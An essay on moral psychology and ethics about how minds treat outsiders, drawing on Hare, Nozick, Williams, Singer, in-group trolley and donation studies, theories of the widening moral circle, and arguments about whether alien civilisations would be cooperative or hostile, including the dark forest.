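Uhlmann and colleagues asked 144 students about military attacks that would foreseeably kill civilians. Conservatives were more accepting when American forces killed Iraqi civilians than when Iraqi insurgents killed American ones. The attackers' nationality changed along with the victims', so this may have been loyalty to American troops more than indifference to Iraqis. The studies are small, and several of the effects are only just statistically significant. Still, if people adjust their principles when they know exactly how many will die,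 they may find it even easier to adjust an estimate of how dangerous their enemies are.

The philosopher R. M. Hare thought utilitarians should deal with such errors by reasoning at two levels. In everyday life, people should follow firm rules, such as the rule against killing the innocent, and they should use utilitarian reasoning mainly to choose those rules when they are calm and well informed. Suppose leaders conclude in 100 separate cases that killing one innocent person would save five, but are right in only 10. If they act every time, they will kill 100 people and save 50, so a rule against such killings would result in 50 fewer deaths. The rule is better on utilitarian grounds if the leaders are right less than 20 per cent of the time.

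Following rules protects outsiders only as long as the reasoner expects to make mistakes. Hare imagined an archangel with superhuman powers of thought and no human weaknesses, who would not need the rules. A mind that believed it was close to an archangel might drop them, and that belief could be mistaken. Carlsmith adds that someone who keeps a rule for its good results must, in hard cases, trust something they have not fully calculated.

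Nozick instead treated rights as side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal. If killing were just a very bad outcome, an agent could justify killing one person to prevent two other killings. A side constraint forbids this, so it protects the traveller whatever the surgeon calculates. Critics ask why someone who thinks killing is terrible should let more of it happen. Nozick left open whether such constraints would still hold if respecting them led to catastrophe, which is what people who want to strike first say they are trying to avoid.

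### Which side to take

Bernard Williams doubted that people should be impartial about their own species. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, he imagined benevolent, fair-minded and well-informed aliens who conclude that their part of the universe would be better off without humans. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left for a human to ask.

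He thought that nothing, including humans, is important from the universe's point of view, because the universe doesn't have one. People can judge what matters only from a human point of view, and from that point of view, the fact that someone is human can be a reason to take their side. He didn't think this made cruelty to animals acceptable, because concern about their suffering is also a human concern.

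Peter Singer answered that people have asked the same question to demand loyalty to a race or a nation. He thinks species is no better a reason than race for giving someone's interests more weight. If the aliens had considered everyone's interests fairly and reached the right conclusion, Singer would side with what was right rather than with his species.

Singer's answer is strong against anyone who would harm outsiders merely for being outsiders. But the humans in Williams's story are resisting their own destruction, and they can believe they are entitled to do so without believing they may destroy the aliens to make room for themselves. A different problem for Williams is that if humans may side with humans, aliens may presumably side with aliens, so loyalty gives both sides a reason to keep fighting.

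### Respecting agents with different values

Carlsmith suggests a way to limit such conflicts without requiring complete impartiality. He thinks a decent agent gives some weight to what others want because they want it, even if their values differ from its own. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them. But he rejects the version of utilitarianism that tries to satisfy every preference, partly because it would have to count the preferences of sadists.

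A large enough gain could still outweigh such a reason, so stronger protection comes from boundaries, Carlsmith's term for norms about what belongs to whom and what people may do to one another. He imagines law-abiding people who mainly want to make paperclips. The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence that turns everything, including people, into them. Carlsmith's paperclip makers only fill their own garages and harm nobody. A utilitarian might regret that they don't use their money to make someone happier, but Carlsmith thinks their neighbours should leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector.

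Suppose these people became so successful that they could lawfully turn most of the universe's resources into paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste. He still distinguishes it from killing people and taking what they have, because those who compete for unclaimed resources haven't attacked anyone. Wanting to put the resources to better use therefore doesn't justify the violence that people may use against an invader.

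Carlsmith does allow force to stop serious abuse within someone else's territory, such as torture or genocide. He also allows killing in self-defence when it is necessary and proportionate. By that standard, a 1 per cent chance that a population will attack would hardly justify destroying it, even though the utilitarian calculation above supports doing so. But he doesn't say how likely an attack must be to justify killing, so a frightened agent could still describe a first strike as self-defence. He also admits it is hard to say when something becomes someone's property, or whether wild animals have a right to their territory.

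### Care and rules can leave outsiders out too

A mind that rejects utilitarianism can still be dangerous to outsiders. In *Dying and killing*, Swann et al. (2010) asked 62 Spanish students to imagine a trolley that would kill five Spaniards unless the student jumped in front of it. Of the students whose personal identity was fused with that of their country, 75 per cent said they would jump, compared with 24 per cent of the others.

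In a second study, 207 students could save five Europeans by jumping or by diverting the trolley towards one Spaniard. They could also do nothing:

| Choice | Fused with Spain | Not fused |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 63% | 24% |
| Sacrifice one Spaniard | 5% | 14% |
| Let five Europeans die | 32% | 63% |

In a third study, participants imagined that one trolley was about to kill five Europeans and another was about to kill five Americans, and that they could die to save one group or the other. Most of the fused Spaniards chose to save the Europeans. They didn't rate Americans significantly less favourably than other participants did, and dislike of Americans did not explain their choices. They seem to have felt a bond with Europeans that they didn't feel with Americans.

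An impartial utilitarian would have no reason to prefer either group of five, so favouring Europeans in this case didn't reduce the number of lives saved. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* describes a case in which partiality would mean fewer lives saved. Fused activists were more willing than others to die for one fellow activist, even when they could have saved five activists from the opposing side instead. Utilitarian reasoning would have favoured the five outsiders. All these choices were hypothetical, and some people who say they would die for their group wouldn't.

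*Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* is more hopeful, and *The “Bright Side” of Identity Fusion* suggests that fused people may view outsiders more favourably if those outsiders are familiar and pose no threat. But people are most likely to attack outsiders who do pose a threat, and someone who helps only unthreatening outsiders won't protect them.

Rules can also leave outsiders unprotected, because a rule against killing people covers only those whom the rule-follower counts as people. Nozick discussed a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which allows people to sacrifice animals for a greater total benefit but not to sacrifice one another. Under this position, a creature's protection depends on whether it is classed as a person or an animal.

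People who are formally equal under a law may also receive unequal protection when courts enforce it. *Does it matter who harmed whom?* (McKee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of death sentences in the US state of Georgia. Defendants accused of killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those accused of killing black victims, even after the researchers allowed for 39 other factors.

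McKee and colleagues then asked 6,354 people in Brazil, China, Korea, Romania, Britain and the United States to rate how wrong it was for someone to hurt another person, physically or emotionally. The insiders in these stories were people such as relatives, and the outsiders were strangers. These are the estimated ratings, out of 100, for Brazilians who felt equally close to both people:

| Who hurt whom | Emotional harm | Physical harm |
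|---|---|---|
| Insider hurt insider | 83.8 | 91.6 |
| Insider hurt outsider | 87.3 | 91.7 |
| Outsider hurt insider | 86.8 | 95.5 |
| Outsider hurt outsider | 81.9 | 89.3 |

Participants judged an outsider more harshly for hurting an insider than for hurting another outsider. But they thought it about as wrong for an insider to hit an outsider as to hit another insider, and slightly worse to hurt an outsider emotionally than an insider. McKee and colleagues had expected people in more collectivist countries to judge insiders and outsiders differently from people elsewhere, but the results didn't support this. Judgments differed between countries by up to 16 points, much more than the differences in the table.

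This is some reassurance that ordinary rules against harm extend to strangers. But nobody in these stories gained anything important from the harm, and the strangers weren't enemies, so the results don't show whether people would still condemn an insider who hurt a stranger to save several members of the family.

### Do people maximise impartially?

Many people's answers to a sacrificial dilemma depend on who the victim is. In *Evolution and the Trolley Problem*, Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues (2010) found that people chose to save five people over one unless the one was young, a relative or a romantic partner.

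Partiality of this kind isn't necessarily selfish. Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas*, asked students in Iran and the United States to rate sacrifices from −3 (not appropriate at all) to 3 (definitely appropriate). Sacrificing oneself averaged 0.82, sacrificing a stranger −0.14 and sacrificing a close relative −0.67. The students favored relatives over strangers in their ratings, but they didn't favor themselves over either.

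People also distinguish between strangers. In *On the wrong side of the trolley track*, Cikara, Farnsworth and colleagues (2010) asked participants about sacrificing one person to save five, and varied who the people were. Participants found the sacrifice most acceptable when it saved members of their own group, such as other Americans, and when the victim belonged to a group that people look down on, such as the homeless. The number of lives saved was always the same, so an impartial utilitarian would have given the same answer in every case.

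These dilemmas involve real social groups, about which people already have strong feelings. Roets, Bostyn and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, used groups that meant almost nothing. They asked 946 students in four samples to choose between two paintings, then told each student which painter's group they belonged to. In the first two samples, the group depended on the student's choice, but in the last two, the researchers put everyone in the same group. Each student then divided points between two others, usually one from each group. More points meant an easier and shorter task for the student who received them, and the person dividing the points got nothing. A typical choice was:

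| Option | Member of own group | Outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Maximising | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Competitive | 7 | 2 | 9 |

An impartial utilitarian would choose the maximising option. A group-bounded maximiser would choose the competitive one, because it gives the member 7 points instead of 6. In half the choices, the maximising option gave the larger share to the outsider. Some choices involved dividing penalties rather than bonuses.

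In the first two samples, students chose the equal option more than 70 per cent of the time. In the other two, Roets and colleagues made the equal option worse for everyone, for example by giving each person only 2 points, and students still chose it about half the time. In all four samples, students chose the competitive option only 7 to 10 per cent of the time, so group-bounded maximising was rare.

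Students who did maximise were less impartial than they might appear. They chose the maximising option more often when it gave their own group the larger share:

| Sample | Larger share to own group | Larger share to outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (217 students) | 19% | 13% |
| 2 (208 students) | 27% | 14% |
| 3 (268 students) | 46% | 37% |
| 4 (253 students) | 48% | 32% |

Roets and colleagues describe this as almost twice as often, but by their averages it is about one and a half times as often. Students in the last two samples also maximised more when both recipients belonged to their own group than when both were outsiders (50 per cent against 42 in one sample, and 43 against 33 in the other). They couldn't favour one group over the other in those cases, so they seem to have cared slightly more about getting the best total for their own group.

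In every sample, students maximised more when dividing penalties than when dividing bonuses. In the third sample, they maximised 58 per cent of the time for penalties and 25 per cent for bonuses. Most people may therefore be more willing to reason like utilitarians about who should suffer than about who should benefit.

The stakes were tiny, and someone who favours her own group by a few points might not do so if lives depended on it. But the groups were trivial too, and real enemies would give her much stronger reasons to be partial. Roets and colleagues suggest that some students used the maximising option to favour their own side because they could defend it as the best total. Maximising is better evidence of impartiality when outsiders get the larger share.

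## Can minds shaped by group living extend care beyond the group?

People can care about outsiders, and many societies now protect people whom earlier ones would have enslaved or killed. The Bible lets the Israelites keep foreigners, but not one another, as permanent slaves. Plato urged Greeks at war not to enslave other Greeks but allowed them to enslave non-Greeks. Few people would now defend either rule. People's concern could have widened because they heard better arguments, found more outsiders useful as partners, or lived more safely, but these causes wouldn't all extend it to the same outsiders.

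### Argument, partnership and safety

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) compares reasoning to an escalator, because both can take people further than they meant to go. Suppose a woman takes another person's nuts but objects when anyone takes hers. The group will ask her why the two cases differ, and "because it benefits me" won't persuade them. She might say that good warriors deserve more, but then she has to accept a smaller share if her fighting skills decline. In justifying herself to the group, she treats her own interests as no more important than other members'. Singer argues that she will then find it hard to explain why her society's interests should matter more than another society's just because it is hers.

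A nationalist could resist extending her concern to foreigners by proposing that everyone should put their own society first. This rule is impartial in form, since it gives foreigners the same permission. Singer grants that a similar rule, that everyone should pursue their own interests, isn't self-contradictory, but he asks why anyone should accept it. If its defenders say that it makes everyone better off, they are already appealing to everyone's welfare. If they just like the rule, other people's preferences count as much as theirs. This is a good reply to someone who wants a rule she can justify to foreigners, but a contented nationalist may not want one.

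Trade could widen concern without any such argument, by turning outsiders into partners. Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, point out that early humans traded over long distances, married into other groups and formed military alliances, which would have been difficult if they had feared and attacked every stranger. They also cite ultimatum game experiments by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, in which people from societies with developed markets divided money with strangers more fairly than people from societies without them.

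People can deal fairly with outsiders without caring about them, as when a merchant is fair only to keep his customers. Depending on outsiders doesn't always make people treat them well either. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved, who had no power to refuse. Interdependence also gives people little reason to help outsiders who have nothing to offer. Bonobos at Kokolopori were similarly selective, tending to choose cooperative partners from the neighbouring group.

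Buchanan and Powell think people become hostile to outsiders when they grow up among signs of attack, disease or competition for scarce resources. They compare this to water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemicals from predators while they are developing, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Without signs of threat, people's concern can develop more widely. Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning that it is likely to be widespread and stable only where life is secure. Security doesn't guarantee it, since people also need reasons to cooperate with strangers. Because people learn about outsiders largely from what others tell them, a leader can make them less inclusive by inventing a threat.

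| Explanation | Concern widens when | Concern shrinks when | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | people have to justify their actions and notice inconsistencies | people stop asking one another for reasons | count if they can feel pleasure or pain |
| Interdependence | outsiders become useful partners | the partnership ends | count only while they are useful |
| Security | people grow up without signs of threat | threats return, or people believe they have | may count where life is secure |

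These explanations partly overlap, because trade and argument may depend on security. They conflict over cases such as penniless refugees. Singer's argument holds equally well in famine and in plenty. Buchanan and Powell would expect refugees to meet hostility in a famine, but perhaps not in a rich, peaceful country. If only partnership mattered, people with nothing to trade would get little help in either case.

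One of Singer's historical examples fits all three explanations. France used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there. The revolutionary assembly ended this in 1790 because it was contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years, the Code Napoléon restored the restriction for foreigners whose own countries didn't give the French the same right, and this rule lasted until 1819. Singer treats the episode as a victory for reasoning. But the Code's rule was also reciprocal, and France was at war for most of the period, when Buchanan and Powell would expect concern for outsiders to shrink.

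### Are people in safer countries more inclusive?

Buchanan and Powell draw on research by Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found that people tend to favour their own group more in places with more infectious disease. A later study of 42 countries, described by Liu, Choi and colleagues (2023) in *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, gives them less support. In that study, neither disease nor the rule of law nor government effectiveness predicted how strongly people favoured their compatriots.

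Buchanan and Powell could reply that the study measured favouritism, while their theory is mainly about hostility, which they expect to vary more with circumstances. They also allow for long delays. For example, they accept an explanation that traces the American South's honour culture to herders who settled there when theft was common and the law was weak. Such delays make their theory hard to refute by comparing countries at one moment.

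*Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality across 67 countries* found suggestive evidence that moral circles were smaller in countries where people rated their own social and economic position higher on average. The luxury-good view would predict the opposite. Moral circles were also smaller in more unequal countries. Both associations were small, and the first varied greatly between societies, so they are weak evidence against Buchanan and Powell.

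Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, asked 64,000 people in 60 countries how far their altruism depended on their relationship to the recipient. In countries where it depended less, people also trusted a wider range of others. The differences between countries fitted the idea that economic incentives and democracy partly shape whom people want to help. An interdependence account would emphasise the incentives. Democracy might matter because it makes people defend their views in public, as Singer's account requires. However, this survey can't show what caused the differences.

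### People who identify with the world

Differences between individuals may be more informative than differences between countries, since Liu and colleagues report that they explain more of the variation in national favouritism. They studied "global consciousness", which combines identifying with all humanity, respect for other cultures and willingness to help people in other countries. They sorted 11,063 people in China, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States into high, medium and low groups by their answers to questionnaires. Participants then played games with small sums of money:

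- In the charity game, they could give part of about a dollar to an environmental charity in their own country and, in another round, to one in New Zealand.
- In the partner game, they could pass money to someone from their own society or from another one. The researchers doubled whatever they passed on.
- In the public game, they divided ten points between themselves, people from their home region and people from all six societies. The researchers doubled the points for the region and tripled those for the wider group.

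These are the average shares:

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given to own country's charity | 34.4% | 30.7% | 27.4% |
| Given to foreign charity | 32.7% | 27.5% | 24.6% |
| Passed to partner from own society | 58.7% | 53.0% | 50.8% |
| Passed to partner from another society | 56.0% | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| Kept in the public game | 34.1% | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Given to all six societies | 36.8% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

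*People Who Identify with All of Humanity Make Less of a Moral Distinction Between Close and Distant People* reports four studies in China. Participants showed the most concern for family and friends, less for fellow citizens, and the least for foreigners, but these differences were smaller among those who identified strongly with all humanity. That group also gave more to foreigners without giving less to compatriots.

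In the games, global consciousness explained only 0.2 to 2.7 per cent of the variation where the three groups differed reliably. In the charity game, the high group favoured its own country significantly less than the medium group did, but not significantly less than the low group. Fewer than a quarter of participants returned for the first experiment's partner game, about three months after the questionnaires. In that game, the high group favoured its own society less than the low group did, but was no more generous overall. Questionnaires can therefore identify people who are slightly more willing to help foreigners, but they don't show whether argument, trade or a safe childhood made them that way.

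### Equal need, unequal donations

People might favour their own country because they think help will do more good there. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, ruled out some reasons for that belief. They repeated four studies from 2011 with 1,403 Americans, asking most of them to divide money between a charity for children in their own country and one for children elsewhere. They told participants that the children were equally needy, and sometimes that each child would benefit equally. On average, participants gave between 35 and 39 per cent to the children abroad.

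In another version, the children at home lived in a distant part of the country, and the participants knew none of them. They still preferred the charity for children at home, whether the alternative helped children in India, Eastern Europe, China or Africa. Shared nationality evidently mattered even when participants did not know the children.

The split could make people look more impartial than they are, because participants seem to like dividing donations for its own sake. In other questions, they gave 13 to 19 per cent to a less effective charity that helped the same kind of people, and some of the money for children abroad may have come from the same habit. The split also doesn't show that people value a foreign child's welfare at about 60 per cent of a compatriot's, because someone who valued the foreign child even slightly less, and wanted the best total by her own standard, would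 give everything to the children at home.

The donations were also imaginary, and people asked about imaginary money may describe how they would like to give rather than how they would actually give. In the same research, participants said they would give about 65 per cent to a charity that kept donors anonymous and only 35 per cent to one that published their names. Yet Chan and Feldman cite a study of real donors on the fundraising site GoFundMe, only a third of whom chose to stay anonymous.

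### Does meeting outsiders help?

Rats that lived with one member of another strain later freed strangers of that strain, and people may also become friendlier to a group after getting to know some of its members. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes Pettigrew and Tropp's review of 515 studies, which found that people with more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it. But Paluck, Green and Green found only 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects after a delay, and those studies had more mixed results.

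Random assignment matters because friendly people may seek out contact. *Longitudinal associations between intergroup contact and intergroup trust among adolescents in ethnic regions of China* makes this point about people who already trust the other group. In *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution*, Bond, Dixon and colleagues (2023) surveyed Black and White people in Britain, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland. They found that good face-to-face experiences were more closely related to prejudice than other forms of contact, such as meeting online. Their Northern Ireland survey followed people over time, which helps to show whether contact or prejudice came first, but a third factor could still have influenced both.

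*Building bridges with awe* cites an average reduction in prejudice of 0.22 standard deviations from contact with sexual minorities. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a typical person after contact would be less prejudiced than about 59 per cent of people without it, compared with 50 per cent if contact had no effect. The improvement is modest, and people who become less prejudiced against a group may still do nothing to help it.

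### Animals as a test

Animals are a severe test of wider concern because they can't argue or take part in politics, and most can't retaliate effectively. Singer holds that anyone who accepts the reasoning for extending concern from tribe to nation to humanity has no good reason to stop there. He argues that if pain matters, it matters in any being that can feel it, so similar pains deserve equal consideration. This doesn't mean that a mouse's life is worth as much as a person's, since people have plans and interests that mice lack. He doesn't extend this consideration to trees because, in his view, they can't feel anything.

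Most people's behaviour falls far short of this. Many who would be horrified to see someone kick a dog buy meat from pigs that spent their lives in crowded sheds, and they may sincerely regard themselves as kind to animals. *Moral expansiveness short form* explains that psychologists now measure moral concern by degrees. A small degree of concern is enough to produce both kinds of behaviour. Someone who gives a hen's welfare a little weight may gladly rescue one hen and still eat another.

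People's concern for distant strangers can be just as limited. Singer observed in 1981 that the average American accounted for about 2,000 pounds of grain a year, mostly because farmers fed it to animals first, while the average Indian used about 450. People in rich countries spoke of human brotherhood but didn't change their diets to help the hungry.

None of the three explanations does very well on this test. Intensive animal farming developed in some of the world's safest and richest countries, so security can't have been enough to extend care to animals. Farmers depend on their animals, but the animals can't bargain for better treatment. Most people who hear Singer's argument go on eating meat, whether or not they can answer it. Yet some people do give up meat, and others campaign for animals that will never do anything for them, which interdependence can't easily explain. *Butchering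 Benevolence* argues more broadly that standard evolutionary explanations seem unable to account for concern that goes beyond useful cooperators.

### Reason without sympathy

The philosopher David Hume would have doubted that an argument alone could change what people eat, because he held that reason can show people how to get what they want but can't make them want something new. If he was right, Singer's escalator of reason needs a motive, and sympathy is an obvious candidate. Charles Darwin also thought that reason and sympathy were both necessary. In a passage reproduced in the online collection *Expanding circle*, he wrote that as tribes united, "the simplest reason" would show people that they should extend the sympathies they already had to their whole nation.

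Feelings can sometimes widen moral concern without an argument. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* attributes wider concern to awe, which makes people feel small beside something vast. Growing up may also widen concern. *The developmental origins of moral concern* found that older children extended moral concern more widely than younger ones, perhaps because they had become better at reasoning, met more kinds of people or learned what their culture expects. The researchers doubt that children in medieval Europe would have developed the same way.

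Motives other than sympathy could also lead people to help outsiders. Singer quotes the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied race in the United States in the years before 1944. Myrdal saw that white Americans felt embarrassed when someone pointed out that their treatment of black people contradicted principles they applied to all human beings. *Debating Buchanan's Our Moral Fate* (2021) discusses a later book in which Buchanan gives an important role to people's wish to see themselves as moral. Someone who felt little for strangers might therefore help them to be consistent or to live up to an ideal. But she could also end the embarrassment by dropping the principle, which sympathy would make harder.

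A mind with no sympathy would still have some reasons to treat outsiders well, such as wanting to trade with them, fearing their revenge or needing a good reputation among people who cared about them. Those reasons would disappear once the outsiders were neither useful nor powerful, and they would rarely apply to an animal such as a hen. If the mind also had no wish to be fair or to justify itself, it could accept Singer's argument that its own interests were no more important from an impartial point of view, yet see no reason to adopt that point of view.

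## What could be expected of intelligent life that evolved elsewhere?

Beings that could build radio telescopes or spacecraft would probably have learned to cooperate with one another, but they could still be indifferent or hostile to people. Nobody has detected such beings, so every prediction about them is extrapolated from life on Earth, where animals and people often treat companions much better than strangers.

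### Why a technological species would probably be social

In *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow argues that any species people could communicate with must be social and cooperative, because advanced technology requires culture. By culture he means a large store of information that individuals learn from one another and add to over generations. No individual could work out metallurgy, mathematics and radio alone in a normal lifetime. Octopuses are clever, but mothers usually die before they can teach their young anything.

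A single being that lived for a million years might get around this requirement. Otherwise the argument is convincing, but knowledge can also accumulate among people who don't care about one another. A craftsman can teach apprentices for a fee, and an empire can force captured engineers to work for it. Young that need years of teaching may also need adults who are fond of them, but Barkow imagines a species whose young hatch and survive alone, as frogs do, and start learning from others only later. Such a species might have no idea of parenthood.

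The argument also doesn't cover how a species would treat outsiders. Barkow was responding to the science fiction writer David Brin, who warns against sending messages into space and asks whether ideas about human nature would apply to a species descended from wolves or tigers. Wolves share food within the pack and help to raise its pups, but they also kill wolves from other packs. A species descended from wolves could have laws, schools and spacecraft without ever having had a reason to be gentle with strangers.

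Barkow thinks much depends on whom a species competed with as it evolved. If bands of the same species killed one another, as he believes early humans did, the survivors would cooperate well but favour their own group. He admits that this reasoning is somewhat circular, because he infers the killing partly from the favouritism it is supposed to explain. If the rival was another intelligent species, the survivors might be "obligate xenophobes", who would think it insane to make peace with aliens and might search the sky for enemies. Either history could produce the cooperation that technology requires.

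### Would wealth make them kinder?

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) gives a reason to expect old civilisations to be considerate. Vallstrom suggests that civilisations eventually become so rich that they gain very little from taking more. Cooperation would then require them to give up less, and they would have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies. This might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of aliens although the galaxy has had room and time for many civilisations to develop and spread.

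He uses a strict definition of diminishing returns, under which benefits eventually grow no faster than any root of the resources, however high. A logarithm, which adds the same benefit for each tenfold increase in resources, meets this definition. If two beings' welfare is the natural logarithm of their resources, and one with 1,000 units gives one unit to another with 10, the giver loses about 0.001 in welfare and the recipient gains about 0.095. The richer being will therefore give if it values the recipient's welfare at more than about 1 per cent of its own. If it had only 10 units itself, it would lose about 0.105, so it would have to value the recipient's welfare slightly more than its own.

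Wealth therefore lets a being that cares a little about strangers help them a lot, but it doesn't create that care. A rich being that gives strangers no weight will give them nothing unless it expects something back. Vallstrom thinks an old society would probably help another that asked, if helping required little, but wouldn't intervene everywhere. He points out that people wouldn't blame aliens for failing to save the dinosaurs.

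Vallstrom's evidence comes entirely from humans. World output per person has risen by about 1,400 per cent since the start of the Industrial Revolution. Over the last few centuries, homicide has fallen in many places, and people seem to have become less racist and sexist. But education, government and medicine changed at the same time. The countries involved also traded with and copied one another, so they aren't independent tests of how wealth affects an intelligent species. He adds that considerateness, which many of his measures reflect, isn't the same as cooperativeness.

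Experiments give mixed results too. When more money is at stake in the ultimatum game, people reject fewer unfair offers, but they also tend to offer a smaller share. In some experiments Vallstrom cites, people also became more willing to lie as the reward grew.

For some goals, more resources are always useful. One person can use only so much food and space, but a civilisation that wanted as many happy lives as possible could support as many on its thousandth planet as on its first. An impartial utilitarian civilisation might therefore keep expanding long after a comfortable, self-interested one had stopped.

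Vallstrom concludes that old civilisations are probably not utilitarian, because utilitarians would have colonised Earth or intervened to reduce suffering here. This follows only if such civilisations exist and could have reached Earth, since otherwise there would have been no colonisation or intervention anyway.

### Would larger societies be kinder?

Human history offers another reason for hope, though Turchin, who describes it in *Aliens*, doesn't share that hope. He estimates that a person's chance of being killed by someone else has fallen at least tenfold over a few thousand years. He thinks this happened mainly because people learned to cooperate in ever larger societies, which suppressed violence among their own members.

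Wars between these societies grew larger, even as each person's risk of being killed fell. A band of 100 people that loses one member to violence each year loses 1 per cent of its population. A state of 10 million that loses 10,000 people a year loses 0.1 per cent, so each member's risk is a tenth of that in the band, although far more people die.

Bands can grow into states, and states into a united planet, by turning some outsiders into members, without anyone giving more weight to those who remain outside. So this trend need not lead to a peaceful galaxy. Turchin points out that wars between culturally dissimilar peoples are more likely to lead to atrocities, because people more easily regard a very different enemy as less than human. Aliens could regard us as not their own kind without deceiving themselves. Even a planet that had been at peace for a million years might never have had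 to decide how to treat anyone from elsewhere.

### Would only peaceful civilisations survive?

Aggressive civilisations may destroy themselves, which would leave peaceful ones for people to meet. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, see this as one reason to expect long-lived aliens to be cooperative. They also suggest that civilisations that grow too fast may exhaust their resources and collapse. The survivors would have learned to live within limits and might not need to take anything from Earth.

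Selection of this kind would remove civilisations that fight among themselves or provoke someone able to destroy them, but not those that exterminate weaker neighbours. The exterminated neighbours would no longer exist as evidence against the theory.

Humans would also be more likely to meet civilisations that expand. Imagine 1,000 civilisations, of which 990 stay near home and meet one other each, while 10 expand and meet 500 each. The expanding civilisations are 1 per cent of the total but account for 5,000 of the 5,990 encounters, or 83 per cent. Baum and colleagues warn that a civilisation expanding as fast as it can without collapsing would probably consume Earth's resources, and destroy humanity if people got in its way. Most civilisations could therefore be contented and harmless even if most visitors were neither.

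### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) made famous an argument that civilisations should fear one another even if none of them is cruel. It starts from two axioms, which the online essay *Alien Axiology* gives as the claims that a species' main goal is survival and that populations grow exponentially. Since the galaxy's resources are finite, civilisations must eventually compete for them. Mind Matters (2021) names two further assumptions:

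- **Chains of suspicion.** Neither civilisation can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. At a distance of 50 light years, one question and its answer take a century.
- **Technological explosion.** A civilisation that is weak today may advance so quickly that it becomes dangerous before anyone notices.

The safest course, according to this argument, is to stay hidden and destroy any civilisation that reveals itself. Even benevolent civilisations might attack first. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, discuss a similar danger, the Hobbesian trap, in which two sides that can't communicate may attack out of mutual fear. Fear could also keep civilisations silent without leading them to attack, though, and *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) uses "dark forest" only for hiding.

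The second axiom is doubtful. Vallstrom notes that the number of human births peaked in 2012, although people are richer than ever. The advice to strike is also weaker than it looks. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, argues that an attacker can escape punishment only if it identifies every important target, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to retaliate and has no third civilisation ready to respond. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance of punishment is

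1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.185

At 90 per cent, it is 0.34. Multiplying the probabilities assumes they are independent. An attacker that finds every target may also be good at destroying them, so the first figure could be as low as 0.05, but it can't exceed 0.20.

High confidence would be hard to justify. With a million civilisations spread evenly through the galaxy, Korhonen puts the average distance between them at about 200 light years. An attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date when its weapons arrived, and the victims might have settled other worlds by then. Even 5,000 survivors whose numbers grew by 1 per cent a year would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says 700, which would require growth of 2 per cent.)

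He acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover attackers driven by ideology or hatred of aliens. He also assumes that a civilisation with no reason to fear retaliation has little reason to attack, which might not be true of Barkow's xenophobes or of a utilitarian civilisation looking for more room.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined 16 earlier treatments of the choice and found that ten assumed a fixed set of players. In reality, a civilisation that finds a neighbour can't know who else is nearby. Dam calculates how likely an unseen third party must be to act before the answer for two players becomes unreliable. For a civilisation that wants to survive as long as possible, the course that is best without third parties remains best, whatever else the civilisation believes, as long as

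w ≤ m ÷ (m + a(n − 1))

Here w is the probability that an unseen party acts, and m is the extra survival time the course of action would bring if no unseen party acted. The chance of surviving a period without an attack is a, and n is the number of periods after the first. In one example, a neighbour is certain to keep attacking, a is 0.9 and n is 2. Striking adds 0.722 periods of survival, so the limit is 0.722 ÷ (0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445. Over 200 periods, the limit falls to 0.039.

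Beyond the limit, the best choice depends on whether unseen parties would punish or help a civilisation that strikes. When the neighbour is close enough to respond quickly, the limit is below one half unless the civilisation knows that every alternative would destroy it. The same limit applies to the case for cooperating, so this doesn't show that peace is safer.

### Selfish and universalist aliens

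A civilisation that fears nobody might still harm people, for selfish or unselfish reasons. Baum and colleagues call aliens selfish if they value only their own civilisation's interests. Members of such a civilisation may love one another, so their selfishness is group-bounded maximising on the scale of a civilisation. Universalist aliens value something, such as life, happiness or the existence of civilisations, equally wherever it occurs. They would be impartial utilitarians only if they valued welfare and had no rule against causing harm.

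Selfish aliens might leave Earth alone if they had nothing to gain from it. They might want food, slaves or entertainment, but a society that can cross interstellar space can probably make its own food and machines. Korhonen also notes that asteroids and gas giants may offer better resources than inhabited planets.

Universalists could kill people on principle. If they wanted as many lives as possible and could house 50 billion of their own kind on a planet that supports 8 billion humans, they might take the planet. But if an empty planet would do just as well, they could settle there instead, for a total of 58 billion lives. Their principle is therefore most dangerous when room is scarce.

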